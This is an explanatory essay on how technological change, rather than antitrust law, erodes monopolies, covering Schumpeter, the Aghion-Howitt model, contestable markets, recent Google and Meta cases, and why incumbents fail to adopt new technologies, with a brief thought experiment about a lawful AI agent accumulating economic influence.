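# Monopolies eroded by technological change rather than by law

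## What it means for technology, rather than law, to end a monopoly

A monopoly is a market with only one seller, or with one seller so dominant that its rivals' prices hardly constrain its own. Governments have broken up a few monopolies and regulated many more. Many economists, most famously Joseph Schumpeter, have argued that governments seldom need to intervene, because new products and methods keep displacing old ones and the firms that depend on them. The usual examples are IBM, which lost control of computing to the personal computer, and Kodak, whose film business fell to digital photography.

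A monopolist that stays within the law is less worrying if its dominance is likely to end by itself, so how much to fear it depends on what would end that dominance and how soon. Most of the literature on this question is about companies, but the question now also arises for artificial intelligence, since an AI system that can trade and run a business might grow very rich without breaking a rule.

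### Market power and the firms that hold it

Market power is the ability to keep prices or terms well away from competitive levels without losing the business to rivals. The only petrol station on a long desert road has some. Dominance is large and lasting market power, such as Kodak's in film. Kodak had more than nine-tenths of American film sales around 1920 and about nine-tenths in 1976, according to figures Ryan Bourne collected for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. "Monopoly" means the extreme case, and also what American courts call monopoly power.

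Local telephone service in New York, the subject of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), illustrates three more terms. The incumbent is the firm that holds the market, here Verizon. An entrant is a firm that tries to enter the market, as AT&T did by signing up local customers and using Verizon's network to serve them. A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that an entrant faces and that protects the incumbent. Until 1996 the barrier was an exclusive franchise, a legal right to be the only local telephone company in the area.

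Courts can rarely observe what a competitive price would have been, so they usually infer monopoly power from a large market share protected by high barriers to entry. That share depends heavily on how the market is defined. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the owner of Facebook and Instagram had about 30 percent of the time Americans spent in a market that included TikTok and YouTube, and 54 percent if YouTube was excluded. Both figures are well below the 70 to 80 percent that lower courts have generally wanted. The government had argued for a much narrower market that excluded both rivals. A report that a firm has "lost its monopoly" may therefore mean that customers left, or only that the analyst defined the market more broadly.

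### What the law punishes

Antitrust law prohibits monopolizing conduct, cartels and harmful mergers. In the United States, the main provision that applies to a single firm is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which makes it an offence to "monopolize". A plaintiff must prove that the firm holds monopoly power and that it won or kept that power by something other than a better product, good management or luck. Exclusive contracts that shut rivals out can meet the second requirement, but high prices do not. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, states in its *Fact Sheets for Single Firm Conduct* that it is legal to have a monopoly and to charge high prices.

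The reasoning is partly about fairness and partly about incentives. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly* quotes this line in its survey of the case law. The department withdrew that report in 2009, but the decisions it collects are still the leading ones. On incentives, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in the Verizon case that monopoly prices are an important part of the free-market system, because the chance to charge them "at least for a short period" draws people into taking risks.

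Nothing in the legal test limits a lawful monopoly to a short period. If anything, the test implies a longer one, since courts call a position monopoly power only if it is durable. A firm could hold a market for fifty years, charge as much as buyers will pay, and owe no damages. The idea that a lawful monopoly will be short is a forecast about markets, and if it proves right, something other than Section 2 will have ended the monopoly.

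### Four ways dominance ends

A monopoly ends most visibly through a court order or a regulation. The federal government sued AT&T in November 1974 to break up its national telephone system, and AT&T agreed to a breakup in January 1982. Local monopolies remained, and in 1996 Congress required incumbents such as Verizon to share their networks with entrants. When Verizon failed to fill rivals' orders, regulators made it pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the rivals. Such interventions are uncommon. *The Arc of Monopoly* (Picker 2019) counts nine civil cases filed by the Justice Department under Section 2 in the 1990s and one between 2000 and 2018. Enforcement has since revived without a return to breakups. After a judge declined to break up Google's advertising business in September 2026, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that federal agencies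 had lost all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still ahead.

Dominance can also end when ordinary rivals arrive with much the same technology. Xerox brought out the first modern photocopier in 1960 and held nearly the whole market in 1970. Then its patents expired, and IBM, Canon, Ricoh and others entered with smaller and cheaper copiers. By 1978 Xerox's share had fallen to 54 percent. Law was also involved, because a patent is a legal barrier with an expiry date, and Xerox spent those same years fighting an antitrust suit.

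Unlike law, a new technology ends a monopoly by making people want something else, while the incumbent's product stays as good as it ever was. Apple's iTunes store had about 70 percent of digital music sales in 2010, when the Justice Department was looking into Apple's conduct. Streaming services such as Spotify and Pandora drew customers away by offering whole libraries by subscription, though nobody beat iTunes at selling songs for 99 cents. By 2018, downloads of every kind brought in 11 percent of American music revenue, down from 42 percent five years before.

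A firm can survive the end of its monopoly, as Apple did. It started a streaming service in 2015, and by March 2018 it had slightly more American listeners than Spotify. The end of a monopoly also doesn't have to make the market competitive. One browser was dominant for most of the period from 1996 to 2019, although the leader changed twice. Around 90 percent of internet users browsed with Netscape in 1996, and by 2001 Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 88 percent. Bourne estimated that Google's Chrome would have about 64 percent by the end of 2019.

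Technology's role is hard to separate from law's when a new technology gets its opening because law has restrained the incumbent. Mobile telephony, which seems to have ended the old American telephone monopoly, may be an example. Landlines peaked at about 192 million in 2000, and by 2016 there were some 400 million wireless connections. Wireless carriers need radio spectrum, and the government auctioned the crucial licences in 1994 and 1995, selling ninety-nine of them for just over $7 billion. Picker points out that an undivided AT&T would have been the leading potential buyer. Because of the breakup, its former regional companies were bidding against it. Picker suspects that the breakup mattered most here, although its immediate target had been long-distance calls. Picker also warns that it is "almost always impossible to see the world that would have resulted" from a different history.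 The same problem arises with IBM, which was fighting a federal antitrust suit when the personal computer appeared.

Internet search may become the next example. A federal judge found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, mainly by paying browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers billions to make it the default search engine. Chatbots appeared while the case was under way. No witness at the first trial described them as a near-term threat to search, but the first witness at the later hearing on remedies focused on them. *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the resulting opinion by Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, barred exclusive distribution contracts for Google's search engine and its chatbot, Gemini. It also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but did not force it to sell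 its Chrome browser. At that point, no rival had taken market share from Google, and chatbots were not close to replacing search engines.

If chatbots do replace search engines, a skeptic about antitrust will say that they developed independently of the court case and would have won anyway. A defender will answer that Google had already shown how to buy up the routes by which a newcomer reaches users, and that the court blocked that method just in time. Some critics think the court did too little to support even that defense. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, grants that Google first won search with a superior tool, but complains that two judges have now found it broke the law and still let it keep its competitive weapons. Both sides have appealed the search ruling, and according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*,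 they asked for argument as soon as December 9, 2026.

Classifying a case like this depends on two separate questions. The first is whether the new technology could have displaced the incumbent on its own, and the second is whether the law took away some means the incumbent had of stopping it. The answer to both can be yes.

### The skeptical argument in six premises

Bourne's 2019 paper for the Cato Institute is a clear modern statement of the case for leaving monopolies to technology. It runs through firms that commentators once thought unassailable, among them the grocery chain A&P, the social network Myspace and the phone maker Nokia, and concludes that antitrust policy aimed at future dominance is "a fool's errand". Bourne does not number the steps, but the argument needs all of these:

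1. Dominance rests on a particular technology. The firm is very good at making or distributing one kind of thing, and the advantage loses its value when buyers turn to another kind.
2. Replacements keep arriving. No product is so good that nothing better, or better for most purposes, will come along.
3. Incumbents usually fail to take the replacements over. If they succeeded, the same firm would simply carry its dominance into the next market.
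4. Outsiders can obtain what they need to enter, which means money and skilled people, and also suppliers and a way to reach customers.
5. This happens soon enough to undo the harm that the monopoly does in the meantime.
6. Law contributes little. Dominance would have ended at about the same time without it.

The first four, if true, show that dominant positions erode. That alone is no reason to be relaxed about them, because the erosion might take a lifetime. Schumpeter, whom Bourne quotes on this point, wanted people to judge capitalism "as it unfolds through decades or centuries". That is a sensible way to judge an economic system, but it doesn't help customers who are overcharged in the meantime. A photographer who overpaid for film in 1930 got nothing back when digital cameras arrived. Some harms are never reversed, such as when nobody develops a rival product because investors see no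 way into the market.

Bourne's evidence for the sixth premise is also more mixed than the conclusion suggests. A&P had close to 15,000 stores in 1935. A 1936 federal statute then took away the discounts it could demand from suppliers, and in 1946 a court found it guilty under the Sherman Act. Bourne thinks both were bad economics, and says the legal campaign did not help A&P as it tried to move to supermarkets. If so, law helped to end A&P's dominance, wisely or not. But it is doubtful that A&P was very dominant, since the five largest grocery chains together had about a quarter of the market in 1935. And a list of dominant firms that fell, however long, cannot show how often such firms fall, because it leaves out the ones that didn't.

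Still, the skeptic has a better argument for the sixth premise than A&P, which is that courts are badly placed to forecast technology. Mehta admitted this, writing that in the Google case the court was being asked to "gaze into a crystal ball". The government sued Meta in 2020, alleging a monopoly in sharing with friends. The judge's 2021 and 2022 opinions on whether the suit could go ahead did not mention TikTok. By 2025, after five years of litigation, TikTok was Meta's fiercest rival, and friends' posts took up only 7 percent of the time Americans spent on Instagram. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that year that whatever power Meta once had, it held no monopoly now. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission wants an appeals court to reinstate the case. A defender of antitrust can reply that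 courts should be faster, and that even a late remedy may deter the next firm.

### An AI agent that breaks no rule

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps by acting in the world, for example by trading, contracting and running software. Suppose that one agent does this better than any person or competing system. It reinvests its earnings, buys computing capacity, property and shares, and becomes a supplier that thousands of businesses would struggle to replace. It deceives nobody and honours every contract. American antitrust law would give a court no ground to act against the agent's owner, because that law is meant to protect success through superior skill. The agent might never hold a monopoly in any single market, yet have a great deal of influence across many of them. Safeguards that depend on detecting broken rules would not apply. The only remaining check is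 the expectation that a better agent will take the business away, which is only as reliable as the six premises are when the incumbent is wealthy software. Two of them look doubtful. Land and shares keep their value when the method that earned them goes out of date, so the agent's position may not depend on a particular technology for long. And if its owner can swap in a newer model, the agent may find it much easier to adopt the replacement technology than a film manufacturer did.

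## Creative destruction and contestable markets

The skeptic's first two premises are that dominance rests on a particular technology and that replacements keep arriving. Both go back to chapters VII and VIII of Joseph Schumpeter's *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (1950; first published 1942). Schumpeter, an Austrian economist who taught at Harvard, thought his colleagues were judging big business by the wrong kind of competition.

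### Competition from new things

Schumpeter thought competition from new products, production methods, sources of supply and ways of organizing a business mattered far more than competition on price. Textbooks mostly described price competition, in which several firms make the same thing in the same way and each tries to win customers by charging a little less. Price cuts take some of a firm's profit, but competition from new products and methods strikes at existing firms' "foundations and their very lives". Schumpeter compared the difference in force to that between a bombardment and forcing a door. He called the process creative destruction because new products and methods replace the old ones and ruin the firms built on them.

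Schumpeter used an example from retailing to show why the entry of similar firms might not lower prices. Shopkeepers in a neighborhood may settle into a routine in which nobody cuts prices. If another shop of the same type opens, each shop has fewer customers to cover its costs, and prices may even rise. New kinds of retailer, such as the department store, the mail-order house and the supermarket, break up this routine.

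Schumpeter also believed that this kind of competition works as a threat: "It disciplines before it attacks." A sole seller who expects high prices or a stale product to attract a newcomer will, in the long run, behave much like a firm with rivals. Schumpeter said this happens in "many cases, though not in all". Small shopkeepers were one exception, because the threat only disciplines firms that can respond, and a shopkeeper who sees a supermarket coming can do little if it sells goods at the price he pays for them.

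The American car industry was a better case for Schumpeter. Three companies made over 80 percent of sales, and he thought that any lapse in quality, or any attempt to combine into a monopoly, would bring in new competitors. He had no test of this, and observed only that it was "not obvious" that perfect competition would have given the public better or cheaper cars.

Schumpeter wrote that long-run monopoly is extremely rare "unless buttressed by public authority", as with an exclusive franchise. But he was using a very strict definition, under which a monopolist's sales don't depend on anything other firms do. A company with nine-tenths of a market and a few struggling rivals would probably not meet that definition, but it could still have a great deal of market power. Schumpeter also allowed that a single seller could keep its position for decades, provided that it "does not behave like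 a monopolist". He thought short monopolies were common, and one of his examples is a village grocer on the Ohio River during a flood.

He acknowledged that the process works slowly. He wrote that one had to look at about forty-five years to judge fairly how far prices had fallen for aluminum, rayon or cars. Such a long period counts against the skeptic's fifth premise, that displacement comes soon enough to undo the harm.

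Schumpeter spends much of chapter VIII defending business practices that look monopolistic, such as long contracts and spare capacity kept to fight off rivals. He compared them to brakes, which let people drive faster. He argued that a new field open to everybody at once may attract nobody. Nobody will pay to develop a product that anybody can copy the day it appears. The occasional enormous profit encourages firms to invest. By his account, about half of American corporations in the prosperous 1920s lost money, broke even or earned too little to have justified the investment, and they kept trying partly because a few others had done spectacularly well.

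Schumpeter wrote that his argument did not amount to "a case against state regulation". He opposed indiscriminate trust-busting, but thought it conceivable that an economy run entirely by cartels would "sabotage all progress". Where a cartel brought no better methods, he accepted the textbook result that prices rise and output falls.

These chapters support the second premise better than the first. Schumpeter cited the history of transport from the mail coach to the airplane, and of power from the water wheel to the modern generating plant. Such histories show that replacements arrive but not how often, and he noted that they come in rushes separated by quiet periods. The first premise has less support than people who cite him tend to assume. He listed abler people and a "disproportionately higher financial standing" among the advantages of large firms, and a firm doesn't lose either as soon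 as its product goes out of date.

### What a temporary monopoly is worth

Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned creative destruction into a mathematical model in a 1992 article. In the model, the firm with the best version of a product earns a monopoly profit until someone else invents a better one. Inventions arrive at random, at an average rate of m per year, regardless of how long the current leader has held its position. A monopoly therefore lasts 1/m years on average, or ten years if m is 0.1.

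The value of such a position follows from comparing it with money in the bank. Call the value V, the yearly profit π and the interest rate r. An owner who sold the monopoly and banked the proceeds would earn rV a year. An owner who keeps it earns π, but runs a yearly risk m of losing V. At a fair price the two come to the same, so rV = π − mV, which gives

V = π / (r + m).

The risk of displacement lowers a monopoly's value exactly as an addition to the interest rate would. The table gives the value of a monopoly with a profit of $10 million a year, at an interest rate of 5 percent, under four assumptions. The last two extend the basic case to allow for things a real incumbent might do or own.

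| Assumption | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monopoly is permanent | 10 / 0.05 | 200 |
| Displacing inventions arrive at 10 percent a year | 10 / (0.05 + 0.10) | about 67 |
| The incumbent manages to halve that rate | 10 / (0.05 + 0.05) | 100 |
| 4 of the 10 in profit would survive displacement | 6 / 0.15 + 4 / 0.05 | 120 |

The threat of displacement takes away two-thirds of what a permanent monopoly would be worth to its owners. It doesn't help customers, because the profit stays at 10 until the better product arrives. The formula doesn't capture Schumpeter's claim that competition disciplines before it attacks. In the model, the previous best product holds the price down, because buyers can go back to it if the new one costs too much. Ten years is also only an average. With random arrivals at this rate, a reign has about a 37 percent chance of lasting more than ten years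 and about a 5 percent chance of lasting more than thirty.

In the model, a new monopolist replaces the old one. Buyers get better and better products, but always from a single dominant seller. An economist interested in growth may be happy with that, but someone worried about the power of dominant firms has less reason to be, since that power only passes from one firm to the next.

The rate m itself depends on how much outsiders spend on research, and they spend more when the prize is bigger. If everybody expects the next winner to last only a couple of years, the prize shrinks and research falls with it. Incumbents in the model do no research because a new product would replace profits they already earn. The model also assumes the skeptic's first premise, since a displaced firm loses everything at once. The last row of the table relaxes this assumption. If two-fifths of the profit comes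 from assets that stay useful, such as land or a trusted name, the position is worth nearly twice as much as the basic formula implies.

The third row matters most for antitrust. An incumbent that halves the arrival rate of inventions that could displace it raises the value of its monopoly from 67 to 100. It would therefore pay up to 33, more than three years' profit, for any means of doing so.

Aghion and Howitt shared half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for this theory; the other half went to the economic historian Joel Mokyr. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warned in its announcement, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), that established companies and interest groups will block innovation if nobody manages the conflicts that creative destruction causes.

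Aghion, one of the two people who modelled creative destruction mathematically, has since applied the same warning to AI. In a speech to a Shanghai conference in September 2026, reported in *诺奖得主阿吉翁：学校应保留部分“不用AI”的学习* (Zhao, 2026), he estimated that AI could add about 1.08 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, but said that this depends partly on competition policy. He cited the American information technology boom of 1996 to 2005 as a precedent. Productivity rose and a group of "superstar" firms grew quickly, but industries became more concentrated, the rate of new firms entering began to fall around 2000, and productivity growth later dropped. That sequence fits the theory, though it doesn't rule out other causes. Aghion also noted that a few large companies already dominate cloud computing and that the market for the graphics processors used for AI is highly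 concentrated. *Europe must embrace AI's 'creative destruction', Nobel economist says* (Euronews, 2026) reports that two months after the speech, he urged the European Union to encourage new players in the AI market.

### Contestable markets

*Contestable Markets and the Theory of Industry Structure* (1982), by William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig, offers a different theory, in which the threat of entry can protect customers immediately. A market is contestable if it is so easy to enter and leave that even a sole seller must behave as if it had rivals. A newcomer to such a market needs no invention because it uses the same technology as the incumbent. It can sell to the same customers and enter before the incumbent changes its price, and it has no sunk costs, meaning money that it could not recover on leaving.

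Suppose only one airline flies between two towns. A flight costs $8,000, including a normal return on the plane, and carries 100 passengers, so the airline breaks even at $80 a ticket. It charges $120. A rival can send over a plane, fill it at $110 a ticket and make $3,000 a flight. When the incumbent cuts its fare, the rival moves the plane to another route and keeps its profit. Economists call this hit-and-run entry. An incumbent that foresees it will charge $80 from the start, so passengers will get a competitive fare even though only one airline flies the route.

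The result can fail if the assumptions change slightly. Suppose the rival must first spend $60,000 on advertising and airport fittings that it can't resell, and the incumbent matches its fare after a week. At two flights a day, the rival makes $42,000 in that week, which is $18,000 less than it spent, so it stays out of the market and the fare remains $120.

Airline routes looked like the best real example of a contestable market, because an airline can move its planes, its most expensive asset, to another route. The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, which let economists test the idea. If routes were contestable, fares would depend on costs, and the number of airlines on a route would hardly matter. But David Graham, Daniel Kaplan and David Sibley found in 1983 that fares were higher on more concentrated routes, even after allowing for differences in cost. Steven Morrison and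 Clifford Winston concluded in 1987 that potential rivals had some effect on fares, but less than rivals already flying the route. In 1989 Severin Borenstein found that an airline with a large share of the passengers at an airport could charge more on its routes from there.

The reasons are similar to those in the example. An airline can change a fare in hours, much faster than a newcomer can start a service. Newcomers also need gates and must win over passengers who collect another airline's frequent-flyer points. By 1986 Baumol and Willig had themselves accepted that trucks, barges and even buses might be more contestable than passenger airlines.

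Potential competition had a strong effect on airline fares in one well-defined situation, when Southwest, a low-cost carrier, began operating at both ends of a route but did not yet fly between them. This made its entry on the route much more likely. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found in a 2008 paper that the incumbents cut their fares significantly, and that more than half of Southwest's total effect on those fares came before its first flight on the route.

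This is the best evidence for "disciplines before it attacks", but it doesn't vindicate the theory of contestable markets. Fares fell further once Southwest started flying, so the threat alone did not have the full effect of entry. Southwest also had a cheaper way of running an airline than the incumbents did, which is what Schumpeter meant by a new type of organization. Everybody could already see how it operated, whereas an invention that nobody has made yet is a much vaguer threat.

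A new technology can displace a monopoly even in a market that is not contestable. Schumpeter described a firm that makes paper labels for beer bottles. Potential rivals stay out because they realize that the profits would vanish as soon as they entered. The threat of entry therefore does not lower the price, and the firm can charge brewers more than a competitive price until somebody introduces a metal label and demand for paper ones collapses.

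The reverse case is a lone haulage company in a remote valley. It can't overcharge its customers by much, because anybody with a truck could win them over next week and leave again if the work dried up. Yet nothing has replaced trucks in a century, and the company may remain the valley's only haulier for generations.

Customers are much better off in the second market, even though its monopolist lasts longer. A skeptic who could show that a market was contestable would not need the first two premises or the fifth, because there would be little harm to undo. Showing only that the leader will eventually fall still leaves the skeptic to account for any harm to customers before then.

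### Arguing over what Schumpeter implies for antitrust

People who want very little antitrust enforcement often appeal to Schumpeter. Waller and Sag (2015), in *Promoting Innovation*, call these people minimalists and think they misread both Schumpeter and business. Dominant firms know about creative destruction too, and will do their utmost to prevent the next round. Schumpeter wrote in a later book that a successful entrepreneur can prolong a monopoly with "patents, 'strategy', and so on".

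Waller and Sag propose treating creative destruction as a two-stage process. While a firm is winning its market, the law should be fairly lenient, because the hope of dominance makes people invest. Once the firm has won, enforcers should watch closely for attempts to shut out the next challenger. The arithmetic above supports this distinction. An incumbent with a monopoly worth 67 has a strong motive to spend money on slowing its displacement, and each success makes Schumpeter's process less reliable.

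Hovenkamp (2008), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Antitrust*, begins by conceding more to the minimalists, granting that a practice that looks like an attempt to exclude rivals might be part of an innovative venture with enormous long-run benefits. But many antitrust violations hold innovation back, and the benefits of many other practices are hard to foresee even on Schumpeter's own loose terms. Hovenkamp also warns against using the prospect of innovation to justify broad patent and copyright protection. Those laws have their own excesses, and special interests helped write them.

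In 1951, the year after Schumpeter died, his friend Edward Mason, a Harvard economist, raised a more basic difficulty. *Joseph Schumpeter on Competition* (McCraw 2008) reprints long passages of the critique. Mason thought Schumpeter's attack on static analysis, the study of prices and output with technology held fixed, was "profoundly correct", but he argued that nobody could act on it. A court has to decide about a particular merger or contract now. If the consequences can only be judged over decades and across the whole economy, "informed public action would clearly be impossible". Schumpeter had said that some restrictive practices help growth and others harm it, but gave little guidance on telling them apart.

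McCraw, a historian and Schumpeter's biographer, largely agrees. Schumpeter published about 3.5 million words, and the word "antitrust" almost never appears in them. He thought innovation could come from almost anywhere, and he never stated the "Schumpeter hypothesis", popular since the 1960s, that large firms innovate better than small ones. McCraw guesses that Schumpeter would have admired the young Microsoft and then sided with some of its challengers. McCraw finds the record of antitrust hard to interpret in either direction. U.S. Steel won its case in 1920, yet by 1938 it had lost about two-thirds of the market share it started with in 1901. Standard Oil lost its case in 1911, and McCraw judges that the breakup made the business more efficient in the long run.

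Advocates of "dynamic competition", who want antitrust to put innovation ahead of short-run prices, can reply without relying on Schumpeter's private opinions. David Teece, a Berkeley economist who also chairs a consulting firm, argues in *Understanding Dynamic Competition* (2024) that market share is a very poor proxy for market power where technology is changing quickly, because "unseen" competitors also discipline firms. He and the legal scholar Nicolas Petit made a similar case about the large technology companies in 2021. TikTok's rise during the Meta litigation is a good example of such a competitor attacking an incumbent, but a weaker example of one disciplining it, because a firm can't cut its prices in response to a rival it hasn't noticed. At most, a general fear of unknown rivals may make it spend more on research.

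Teece answers Mason's complaint by describing the monopoly that should worry people as one that earns high profits, doesn't innovate, and is shielded from entry by other innovators. *Rethinking Antitrust*, published in October 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, adopts much the same test. It cites Amazon, which developed the Kindle e-reader while its main business was selling books, and Google, which is building AI into its search engine so that smaller firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't leapfrog it. On this view, large firms that keep making their own products obsolete are behaving competitively, whatever their market share.

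The test is easier to apply than anything in Schumpeter, but a dominant firm can innovate hard and block its challengers at the same time. Google improved its search engine for two decades while paying billions for default placement, and a firm like that would pass the test because of its innovation. ITIF could fairly answer that the test only helps investigators decide where to look first, since it still wants the law to prevent anticompetitive conduct. The two camps are therefore closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both would let successful firms earn a great deal, but they disagree about how suspicious to be of one that keeps innovating.

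ITIF is more concerned that suspicion of incumbents reduces the profits that attract newcomers. In a 2007 paper, Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston found that this trade-off is often weaker than it looks, because every successful innovator is first a newcomer and later an incumbent. A rule that stops incumbents from obstructing newcomers raises the same firm's early profits and lowers its later ones, and the early profits count for more. At the rates used above, a dollar of profit ten years after entry is worth only about 22 cents on the day of entry, because of the interest lost and because the firm may be gone by then. Segal and Whinston showed that some rules protecting newcomers therefore increase innovation unambiguously. Other rules can increase or reduce it, depending on how much the newcomer gains for each dollar the incumbent gives up.

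## Why dominant firms fail to take over the next technology

Rich incumbents often lose to newcomers when technology changes, even though they can copy a rival's product or buy the whole company, and already have customers, factories and a trusted name. Antitrust and innovation policy is often based on the assumption that "anything an entrant can do an incumbent can do better" (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012, *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*). If that were right, the skeptic's third premise would be wrong, and the old monopolist would gain another monopoly with each new technology. Economists and management scholars have proposed several reasons why incumbents lose, some concerning what an incumbent wants to do and others what it is able to do.

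### The profit an incumbent would replace

Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from its product, and a new product would earn $120 million. If the monopolist launches the new product, it loses all sales of the old one, so it gains only $20 million a year. An entrant has no old product to lose and gains the full $120 million. If the new product costs the equivalent of $50 million a year to develop, the entrant will go ahead and the monopolist won't. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this argument in 1962. Economists call this the replacement effect, and business writers usually call it cannibalization.

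Arrow assumed that nobody could compete with the monopolist, even in the new product. Gilbert (2006) notes in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, that this is a strong assumption. It also makes it hard to explain how monopolists fall. Once an entrant is on its way, the incumbent may lose the 100 whether it innovates or not.

Arrow was also writing about cheaper ways of making an existing product. A monopolist that introduces a new product may be able to keep selling the old one and charge different customers different prices. Moresi and Schwartz (2023), in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation*, find that the monopolist can have more reason than a newcomer to add the new product if it appeals to different tastes, as a new flavor of drink does, but not if everyone agrees that it is better than the old one.

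### Paying to keep a rival out

Gilbert and David Newbery replied to Arrow in 1982 by letting an entrant compete for the patent on a new product. Suppose the entrant wins the patent. The incumbent keeps some buyers of the old product, but its profit falls to 40, and the entrant earns 50. If the incumbent wins instead, it keeps the whole market and earns 120. The patent is therefore worth 80 to the incumbent and only 50 to the entrant, so the incumbent will outbid the entrant and keep its monopoly. This strategy, called pre-emption, works because two competitors drive down each other's prices and earn 90 between them, less than the 120 a monopolist would earn.

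The incumbent would pay for a patent even if it never meant to use it. Shelving the new product keeps its profit at 100, which is 60 more than it would earn against a rival. That gain of 60 is still more than the patent is worth to the entrant.

Gilbert acknowledges that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The firm that spends most must be nearly certain to get the patent, and the patent must block every other way into the market. If ten different inventions could replace the old product, the incumbent might have to secure all ten, and the 80 would cover little of the cost.

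Gilbert and Newbery's model also assumes that the two firms can't make a deal after the race. Salant (1982), in a *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that if the winner can sell its patent, entrants that are better at research always win the race. The monopoly can still survive, because the entrant can sell the patent to the incumbent. In the example, both firms gain from a sale at any price between 50 and 80.

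### Racing toward an uncertain date

Nobody knows when research will succeed, which makes it unlike an auction. In *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, Reinganum (1983) assumed that spending more only raises a firm's chance of making the discovery in a given year. The incumbent keeps earning its old profit until somebody succeeds. Because a successful project ends that income, the incumbent has less reason to hurry than the entrant.

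The size of the effect can be worked out for the example. Suppose each firm has a 10 percent chance of success per year and the interest rate is 5 percent. A profit of 120 a year forever is then worth 120 / 0.05, or 2,400. Leaving research costs aside, the value of a firm's position during the race is

(yearly profit while waiting + 0.10 × value if the incumbent succeeds + 0.10 × value if the entrant succeeds) / (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10).

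A firm's incentive to succeed today is the value its position would have after success minus the value it has now. The table shows this incentive for a drastic invention, which leaves the old product unable to compete, and for the milder invention, which leaves the incumbent with 40 and the entrant with 50.

| | Drastic invention | Old product still competes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incumbent's value if it succeeds | 2,400 | 2,400 |
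| Incumbent's value if the entrant succeeds | 0 | 800 |
| Entrant's value if it succeeds | 2,400 | 1,000 |
| Incumbent's value during the race | 1,360 | 1,680 |
| Entrant's value during the race | 960 | 400 |
| Incumbent's gain from succeeding today | 1,040 | 720 |
| Entrant's gain from succeeding today | 1,440 | 600 |

When an invention is drastic, the entrant has more to gain than the incumbent and will spend more on research. In an auction for the patent the two would have tied, since each would pay up to 120 a year. Arrow's conclusion holds again when the date of the invention is uncertain, because the incumbent can expect to earn its old profit for some more years.

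With the milder invention, the incumbent still has more to gain, so uncertainty alone doesn't stop it from pre-empting the entrant. Reinganum's result extends to some inventions that are less than drastic, but Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the entrant. The skeptic can therefore rely on the replacement effect mainly when the new product ruins the old one, because the incumbent may well end up with a product that takes only some of the old one's customers.

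Reinganum's model also leaves out experience, since a firm's chance of success depends only on its current spending. If past research counts and luck matters little, a firm that gets ahead can stay ahead, and its rivals may as well give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) argues that competition is then vigorous only if a follower can leapfrog the leader. Later simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski showed that a leader may also do less research because of what it already knows, while the follower works harder to catch up, so theory alone doesn't settle whether a head start lasts.

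### Knowledge built into the organization

All these models assume that the incumbent could make the new product if it tried. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) doubted this, even for changes that look minor. They distinguished a product's components from its architecture, the way the components fit together. A company that makes large ceiling fans knows a great deal about motors and blades. A portable fan has nearly the same parts, but they interact differently because the motor is smaller, sits in the room next to the blade, and adds to the weight the housing has to carry.

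A company that makes ceiling fans may find it surprisingly difficult to make a portable fan. Early in an industry's life, firms try many designs, as when carmakers built cars with steam, electric and gasoline engines. Once one design has won, they stop exploring alternatives and concentrate on improving the parts. Their knowledge of how the parts fit together turns into habits, such as which teams talk to each other and which information engineers ignore. The ceiling-fan company's motor and blade teams may have settled years ago what they need to tell each other. Both teams are still expert in their own part, so nobody notices that this arrangement doesn't suit the portable fan.

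Henderson and Clark's example is Xerox, which lost half its market share to rivals with smaller and more reliable copiers. The new machines needed little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technology. The company still took almost eight years of false starts to produce a competitive machine.

The other example, the radio maker RCA, supports the theory less well. In the mid-1950s RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio, so they evidently could make one, but the company saw little reason to pursue a product that seemed inferior. Sony used such radios to enter the American market, and for years it made them with technology licensed from RCA.

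### Customers who don't want the new product

RCA's mistake is closer to the kind that interested Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School. For *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he collected the specifications of every disk drive introduced between 1975 and 1994. The industry changed quickly. Of the seventeen firms making drives in 1976, all but IBM's operation had failed or been sold by 1995.

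Christensen found that established disk-drive firms led every change, however difficult, that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted. He called these changes "sustaining". He had expected to find that technology had moved too quickly for the old firms. IBM and its main rivals each spent more than $100 million developing thin-film heads, a new component for reading and writing data. Of the about sixty firms that entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to use thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially.

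The changes that brought down the leaders were technically simple, and most of them made the drive smaller. In 1981, a typical new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes at $200 a megabyte, while the 8-inch drives that minicomputer makers bought held 60 megabytes at $50 a megabyte. The smaller drive was also slower, but it weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited desktop computer makers. Christensen called a product disruptive if it was worse by established customers' standards but had other qualities that a new group of customers valued.

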